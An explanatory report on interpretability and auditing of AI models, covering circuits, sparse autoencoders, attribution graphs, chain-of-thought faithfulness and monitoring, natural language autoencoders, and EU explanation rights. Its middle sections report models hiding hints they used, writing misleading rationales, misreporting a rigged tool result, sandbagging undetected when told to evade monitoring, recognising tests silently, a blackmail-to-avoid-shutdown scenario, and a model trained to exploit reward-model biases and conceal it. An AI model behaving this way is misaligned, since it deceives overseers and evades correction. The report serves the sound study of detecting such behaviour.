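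Yavuz studied models answering questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with their activations from the first step's question made the models prefer the intermediate answer (in this example, "France") to the final one ("Paris") in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. This was more common when the model's confidence had been low (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been high (4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

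The consistency and specificity of circuits also depend on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across tasks in five language models. Circuits made of large components were consistent from one example to the next but much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but changed from example to example. These models are much smaller than those an auditor of a leading AI company would examine.

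### Whether simplicity can choose

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, and interpretability researchers could do the same. This helps exclude explanations that fit only because they are flexible. For example, restricting alignment maps to linear functions rules out many of the maps that fit untrained networks.

Preferring simpler circuits helps much less when mechanisms are redundant. {A} and {B} are equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to choose between them, and the preference has already ruled out {A, B}, the only circuit that survives the further tests. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. Chen and colleagues found a circuit for indirect object identification with only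 three connections, and even then they could forbid any one of the three and still find another good circuit. Preferring simplicity is reasonable as a stated assumption, but a company that reports the smallest circuit it found has not shown that the rest of the network plays no part.

### Whether usefulness needs uniqueness

A pragmatist would say that an explanation only has to be useful. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both without difficulty. On this view, an explanation that lets people predict and control a network is good enough, even if others would do equally well. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard the features of sparse autoencoders as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

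The reply is sound when the competing explanations agree on everything the user needs. Anyone who only wants to predict the output of the two-pathway network can use {A}, {B} or {A, B}. But someone who wants to remove the postcode penalty will fail by acting on either {A} or {B}, so even a user who cares only about usefulness has to settle which explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic aim but points out that a test of usefulness also needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty, because without them it can produce false discoveries.

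For an audit, this suggests checking the claim against every explanation that fits instead of choosing one. If all of them include an estimate of ethnicity that affects the score, the bank's denial is false whichever one is correct. If only some do, the auditor needs an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. Nobody can list all the explanations of a large network, but an auditor can at least search for an alternative to the bank's, penalizing overlap with it as Chen and colleagues did.

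## Completeness: how much of a model an explanation covers

Comparing rival explanations doesn't reveal anything that all of them leave out. Completeness is how much of a model's computation, and how many of its inputs, an explanation accounts for. (Gilpin and colleagues use the word in a different sense, and so does the impossibility theorem for feature attribution.)

An explanation can cover many of a model's inputs but little of its computation, or the reverse. A surrogate rule list gives an answer for every loan applicant, but captures only as much of the network's computation as a few rules can reproduce. A circuit may reproduce nearly everything GPT-2 does with one kind of sentence but not help explain how it handles any other text. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs",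 or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs would require nearly complete coverage of both inputs and computation, while a practical goal may need much less.

Completeness also differs from faithfulness. The bank's explanation that its network "weighs income against debts and ignores everything else" was false. Deleting the last four words would make it true, but it would still leave out postcode, which may be what the regulator wanted to know about. Checking each statement in the explanation would not reveal the omission. Some measures of faithfulness partly test for completeness. The sufficiency gap, for example, grows when the features an explanation marks can't reproduce the output by themselves.

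### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Sparse autoencoders make it possible to measure what is missing, because they try to rebuild the activations they describe. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) sets out a common version. For a vector of activations *a*, the autoencoder computes a list of strengths and then a reconstruction:

*s* = max(0, *Wa* + *c*),

*â* = *b* + *s*₁*d*₁ + … + *s*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Training adjusts *W*, *c*, *b* and the entries *d* to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

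‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *s*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and the researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ. Some versions replace the penalty by keeping only the *k* largest strengths, and others train the autoencoder to preserve the language model's output rather than its activations.

The difference *a* − *â* is the part of the activations that the features don't cover. The loss makes the autoencoder more likely to omit weak signals than strong ones. Suppose an entry has length 1, is at right angles to all the others, and should have strength *s* on some input. The loss is lowest when the autoencoder records *s* − λ/2, or zero if *s* is less than λ/2.

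The list of entries is limited, so it may also leave out rare signals. Leaving out a feature adds roughly its squared strength, multiplied by how often it occurs, to the average error. A feature of strength 1 that occurs on one token in 100 adds 0.01, while a feature of strength 3 that occurs on one token in 100,000 adds 0.00009. If only one fits, training favours the common one, even if the rare one triggers a hidden aim.

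A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### Loss recovered and training compute

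To find out how much the error matters to a language model, researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions, let the model finish its computation, and measure how much worse its predictions become. The usual measure is the model's loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Many papers then report

loss recovered = 1 − (*L*(reconstructed) − *L*(original)) / (*L*(ablated) − *L*(original)),

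where *L*(ablated) is the loss after setting the activations to zero. Doing that usually ruins the model, so the denominator is very large and even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

Some researchers therefore find the point in the original model's training when its loss was the same as it is with the reconstruction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small language model with 67 million parameters. Its method divides the model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts and gives each part an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. It produced about 10,000 active parts, of which about 205 mattered for a typical token.

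The losses and compute figures in the table come from the paper. The "loss recovered" column follows from those losses if the baseline is a model that assigns equal probability to all 50,277 tokens, which has a loss of ln 50,277, or about 10.8.

| Parts in use | Loss | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
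| Less important parts turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The decomposition recovers 96% of the loss when only its most important parts are running, but it then predicts no better than the original model did after 8% of its training. The figures differ so much because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. The last 18% or so of the compute lowered this model's loss by only about 0.01.

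In the best-known estimate of this kind, from 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The modified model performed as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no other published figure besides their own 8–27%, which covers all the layers of a tiny model but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They warn that comparing the percentages assumes that the developers of both models used compute about equally efficiently.

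Other recent results give only the increase in loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports increases of 0.08 to 0.24 across nine open models. The increase was 0.08 for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B, but it probably represents far more training for Gemma, which is a much more capable model. Letting the single direction in which activations vary most bypass the autoencoder reduced the increase by 44% in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 11% or less in the other eight models.

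Equivalent compute is a more demanding scale than loss recovered, but it still measures performance, so a score of 10% doesn't mean that researchers have found a tenth of the model's mechanisms.

### Attribution graphs and their error terms

An autoencoder describes activations at one point in a network and doesn't show how one feature leads to another. To trace these links, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons. The transcoder's features read the activations at one layer and predict the outputs of the neuron blocks at that layer and all later ones. The researchers then replaced the neurons with these features and called the result a replacement model.

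The largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong and those it predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the replacement model departs from the original, so that the two models' activations and outputs match exactly. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. They can then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each token, feature and error term contributes to later features and to the output. The error terms guarantee the exact match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is complete. Arrows lead out of an error term but not into it, so the graph shows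 how much the error contributed but not where it came from.

In one example, the prompt introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group" and begins its acronym with "N", and the model completes it with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the answer. "National" seems to have little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the model's attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain. A reader who took the graph as complete would conclude that the word hardly mattered.

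The graphs are also too large to read in full. By default, the software removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often still remain.

Because the replacement model might work differently from the original, the researchers changed features in the original and found that the effects generally matched the graph, with some deviations. Several other groups have since built their own versions for open models and reproduced many of the findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features. These results are good evidence that the graphs reveal real mechanisms, but each graph covers only the model's choice of one token after one prompt.

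### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Incomplete explanations can still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting prompts in which a user wants something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, including some prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected probes that used only a few autoencoder features to generalize best to the new prompts, because such probes should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

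A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B scored above 0.999 on new prompts. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. Probes that used about twenty features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. These probes scored 0.002 lower than probes on the raw activations when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, and 0.048 lower when they did not. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information about harmful intent, but this barely affected the scores until the prompts changed.

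The autoencoders did help the team find a fault in its data. One feature that separated the two classes well turned out to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless prompts included questions. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues achieved similar results with simpler methods when looking for such faults. Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, though they didn't conclude that autoencoders were useless.

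In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. One reason was that the approximation error of methods such as autoencoders "shows no signs of going away". This error isn't just noise, because larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error. Another reason was self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one, so the experiment understates what that part does. Important behaviour also increasingly involves long reasoning and tool use, which are hard to explain with existing methods.

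The team now measures progress by performance on test tasks, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have trained into a model. It argues that nobody knows how to tell what a method can do from its level of approximation error. It also thinks partial understanding is often enough, citing Anthropic's researchers, who reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested without understanding much about how that awareness worked. According to an interview introduced by Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

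One critic of the announcement objected that major discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Google DeepMind had accepted in the announcement that undirected research might produce the most important insights, but thought too many researchers already preferred it.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the original goal. Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving a personal view, argues that understanding mechanisms matters most when behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao also argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons might stop working without warning. Gao sees measurable progress. In 2022, the published circuit for indirect object identification needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since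 explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trained from scratch to have simple circuits. Gao concedes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests.

A commenter on Gao's essay replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because answering any question about a model perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. The dispute is particularly relevant to audits because test tasks can show that a tool finds planted goals of a known kind, but a company's claim that its model has no hidden goal also covers kinds that nobody has planted.

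### Presence and absence

Suppose the bank denies that its network infers applicants' ethnicity and uses it in the score. An auditor can refute this by finding one well-tested mechanism that does so for even one applicant, without understanding anything else about the network. If the auditor finds no such mechanism, the result supports the denial only for the parts of the network and the kinds of applicant that the search covered, and only if the method would have recognised the mechanism there.

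Explaining most of a network doesn't by itself make it probable that the network doesn't use ethnicity. Suppose the auditor's features account for 99% of the variance in the activations, and an estimate of ethnicity is in the remaining 1%. That estimate could still add 0.03 to an applicant's risk score, raising it from 0.18 to 0.21 and turning an acceptance into a refusal at a threshold of 0.20. Autoencoders tend to lose weak and rare signals, so the part they miss isn't a random sample of the network. If a developer trains a model until a tool raises no alarm, the training may also move the mechanism to where the tool can't detect it.

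An auditor can sometimes put an upper limit on the effect of a model's unexplained part without explaining it. If replacing the activations with their reconstructions changes none of 10,000 applicants' scores by more than 0.002, the net effect of everything the reconstructions leave out is at most 0.002 for those applicants. However, the net effect can be small because two large effects offset each other. One missing mechanism might add 0.03 for members of an ethnic group while another subtracts 0.03 for anyone with a long employment record. If every member of the group in the sample has a long record, the two cancel for them. But a group member who has just started work would receive the full 0.03 penalty.

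Bushnaq and colleagues try to rule out such cases by requiring that the model's output stay nearly the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts is turned down. They tested this by having an algorithm search for the most damaging combination. The decomposition was somewhat robust to a search of 20 steps, but after 160 steps the output barely resembled the original. They don't think complete robustness would necessarily be desirable, but the result shows that parts that look unimportant one token at a time can matter a great deal together.

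For some claims, a complete search is easy. If every weight leading out of the postcode input is zero, postcode can't affect any applicant's score, and the auditor can establish this without understanding the rest of the network. The search only has to cover what could make the claim false, which here is a short list of weights. There is no such list for the claim that the network doesn't infer ethnicity, because the network could infer it from any combination of inputs at any layer.

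## Explanations in words: stated reasoning and translated activations

Attribution scores, circuits and autoencoder features need someone to interpret them, but a language model can generate an explanation of its output in sentences. A bank that uses one to assess loan applications can ask for a reason and receive "the applicant's debts are high for her income", which any customer can understand.

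Explanations in words are the easiest to read and the easiest to mistake for faithful ones. Language models learn from many examples of people giving reasons, so they can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, regardless of what caused it. A written explanation also comes with no measure of its error, whereas anyone can count how often a surrogate disagrees with the model or measure the error that a sparse autoencoder leaves. It can look complete even when it omits the main cause.

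### Reasons given before and after the answer

A language model may write a chain of thought before its answer, and it may also give a reason afterwards if someone asks for one. Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the chain of thought, *y* the answer and *r* the later reason. The model samples them in this order:

*c* from *P*(*c* | *x*), then *y* from *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*), then *r* from *P*(*r* | *x*, *c*, *y*).

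The reason *r* comes after the answer, so it can't have contributed to the answer. At best, *r* is an accurate report of a computation that has already finished. The answer can depend on the chain of thought *c*, and a researcher can test this by editing *c* and checking whether the answer changes.

Sometimes the chain of thought makes no difference to the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of a model released that September, includes an extreme example. The model was asked which official had the nickname "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, a mug and some dust, but the model answered correctly, so the network must have found the answer without help from the text.

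A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so to solve a problem with many dependent steps, such as a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to show how the model reached its answer when the task is too hard to do without one.

### The hint test

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether chains of thought mention something that demonstrably influenced the answer. The method follows work that Turpin and colleagues published in 2023, before models with long chains of thought were common. It has four steps:

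1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option. Only the hint differs between the two prompts, so the change is evidence that the model used it.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in these cases mention the hint.

Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others suggested wrongdoing. One told the model that it had "gained unauthorized access to the system", gave the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it.

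On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint 25% of the time when it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the one about unauthorized access, the figures were 41% and 19%. Chains of thought that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

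Anthropic had noticed that the models seldom needed the unfaithful chains of thought to reach their answers. It therefore trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding correct results. It hoped that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also describe its reasoning more fully. The share of hints that Claude mentioned at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training.

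In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. Claude learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer comes with a hint pointing to fish rather than obesity, and the model writes a long argument for fish.

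### Objections to the test

Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived, that it studied models from only two developers, and that multiple-choice quizzes differ from real work. The questions also weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought. On harder tasks a model might have to write down its real reasoning, so the results shouldn't be applied to long tasks without further tests.

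The inference in the third step also needs care because models sample their answers, so some would change without any hint. If 30 answers in 100 switch to the hinted option and 5 would have done so anyway, only about 25 switches are due to the hint, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention it may be accurate in the other 5. A correct hint might also lead the model to examine an option it had overlooked and find a sound argument for it. Leaving out the professor would then be a smaller omission than leaving out the only reason for the answer.

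The percentages also measure only one kind of omission, so a rate of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of what Claude writes about its reasoning is true. A chain of thought that mentions the professor's opinion could still be unfaithful if it misstates how much the opinion mattered.

An auditor can't conclude that a factor played no part in a decision just because the chain of thought doesn't mention it. In lending, an auditor could test for an omitted factor by changing only the surname on an application. If the decision changes reliably but the chain of thought discusses only debts, the stated reasoning has omitted a cause.

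### Monitoring without a complete account

Reasoning text can still be useful for monitoring, even when it leaves out part of the computation. A person or another language model reads the text for signs of misbehaviour. If a programming model writes that it will alter a test so that faulty code appears to pass, that is reason enough to investigate. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Anthropic says its own results don't make such monitoring entirely ineffective, but that much work remains before it could rule out bad behaviour.

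The relevant property is monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can detect what a model did. In OpenAI's tests, the model performs a task, and a second model answers a question about its behaviour, such as whether an added hint influenced the answer. OpenAI compares the monitor's verdicts with known answers and computes

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that always raises an alarm scores zero.

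### How the 2026 models compare

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought were less monitorable than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter chains of thought, sometimes nearly empty ones, and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in two others. In one of those two, adding a patient's opinion to health questions shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale, much as in the hint test.

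Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often cited the added information. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

Astra can also control its chain of thought much better. OpenAI gave the models ordinary test questions with an extra instruction about the reasoning text, such as to avoid certain words or to alternate capital and small letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, these are the shares that followed the instruction:

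| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

This ability is a bad sign for monitoring because a model that can shape its reasoning text on request might also be able to mislead a monitor with it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. These results show what Astra can do when instructed. In OpenAI's other tests, it broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

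OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning in unrelated text when a task requires it to reason in writing. This supports the idea that chains of thought are most informative when the task depends on them. But fewer tasks now depend on them, because Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without a chain of thought. Evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

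OpenAI is still investigating why control increased. It is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the chains of thought, and it found that control rose together with the ability to work without them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditing techniques need to go beyond reading the chain of thought.

Anthropic's models show some of the same tendencies. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as among the most capable it has tested at controlling its reasoning text. Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness (signs that a model recognises a test) in the earlier Mythos 5, and noted that the model did not always verbalise it. Counting the chains of thought that mention a test may therefore underestimate how often a model recognises one. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found such signs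 in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, but the true difference could be larger because Astra writes less down.

### Translating activations into text

Another approach is to translate a model's activations into words instead of relying on the text it writes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with three copies of the same language model:

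1. The target model, which stays fixed, reads some text. The researchers record its activations *h* at one layer and one token.
2. The verbalizer receives *h* in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description *z* of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one where *h* came from, reads *z* and nothing else, and produces a new vector *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to make the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² as small as possible.

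The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the original activations as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so descriptions that lead to smaller errors become more likely. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The systems in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

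The verbalizer needs initial training, because a language model given raw activations in place of a word otherwise writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This training alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They acknowledge that starting from one model's guesses about another introduces unknown biases.

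### Why accurate reconstruction does not guarantee true text

Training rewards descriptions that allow the reconstructor to recover *h*, even if they are false or unreadable. The two networks could develop a private code, in which word choice or the order of the points carries information that no human reader would notice. In some early runs without the preliminary training, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE increased.

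The researchers looked for such a code in the finished systems by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but that also removes content.

A readable description can be false and still improve the reconstruction. For example, one that names the wrong king of a Korean dynasty may help because it indicates that the passage is about Korean history. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer something plausible from the activations even if the target model never computed it. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are less able to do this because they apply much simpler operations.

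### Checks for invented content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the descriptions contained invented claims about the text that the target model was reading, since these claims could be checked. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims from the descriptions and compared them with the text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme, such as that a passage concerned records of the Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage.

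True statements recur more often than false ones in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern is too noisy to show whether a particular statement is true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details.

These checks can't be applied directly to statements about what the model is planning or suspects, because there is no text to compare them with. Interventions provide some evidence for such statements. Given the first line of a couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor,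 and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

In a harder test, a system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and adding the resulting difference, made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme test because the edit didn't contain the desired output. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

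### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they found such examples.

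In another case, the researchers rigged a software tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491, and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this account. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore interpreted these references as a sign that the model had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive. That interpretation is reasonable, but the descriptions alone can't establish it.

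The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't express. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives these results:

| Source of transcripts | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
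| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the test for destructive actions, the model never said that it suspected a test. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from test awareness. In all eleven tests where they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

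The rates are more useful for comparison than as absolute figures. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, then with 50 descriptions per transcript it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts by mistake. The method can also miss awareness even when the model states its suspicion in writing. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, its written text showed awareness more often than the descriptions did.

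Later models appear to be more aware of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readouts for Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that information, an auditor can't tell how far good behaviour in tests would carry over to real use.

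### Results on a planted hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden aim they already knew. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper on 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these behaviours.

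Without access to the training data, agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the planted aim is a simplified version of a real one.

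The advantage depended on several choices. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the previous rules undervalued it. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, simple text searches worked well and the autoencoders added nothing. The autoencoders also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found.

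The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so it is impractical for an auditor to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor might not be able to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

With a success rate of 15%, a positive finding is worth following up, but a negative one is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden aim. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim of this kind, and the tool would find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After one search that finds nothing, the chance is still 0.085/0.985, or about 8.6%.

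## Auditing with explanations supplied by the audited company

Anthropic's researchers could read the activations of the models they audited. An applicant whom a bank rejects gets only a letter explaining the decision, and an outside auditor may get only a file of decisions and the accompanying letters. The bank wrote those letters using a method and settings it chose. They are good evidence only if someone requires the bank to make them faithful and someone else can tell when they are not.

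### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions based on the output of a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that judge people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body. A refused applicant could therefore ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation, but it may have bought the system from another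 company and know little about how it works.

Article 86 does not mention accuracy, so a bank could meet its literal wording with a clear account that nobody has ever compared with the bank's model. It is still reasonable to argue that a false explanation isn't meaningful. The consumer organisation BEUC holds, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, and a false one would lead them to challenge the wrong thing.

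It is also unclear when the right takes effect. Most of the AI Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the systems Article 86 covers, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. Read literally, the right already exists but applies to no high-risk systems until then. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that starts using its model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design may therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86.

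The amended Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation about a system through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the company. It does not give this power to refused applicants or private auditors. The authorities also have few standards to use so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the Act's harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

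The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted an older EU law on data protection, the GDPR, in a way that comes closer to requiring faithful explanations. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another court asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

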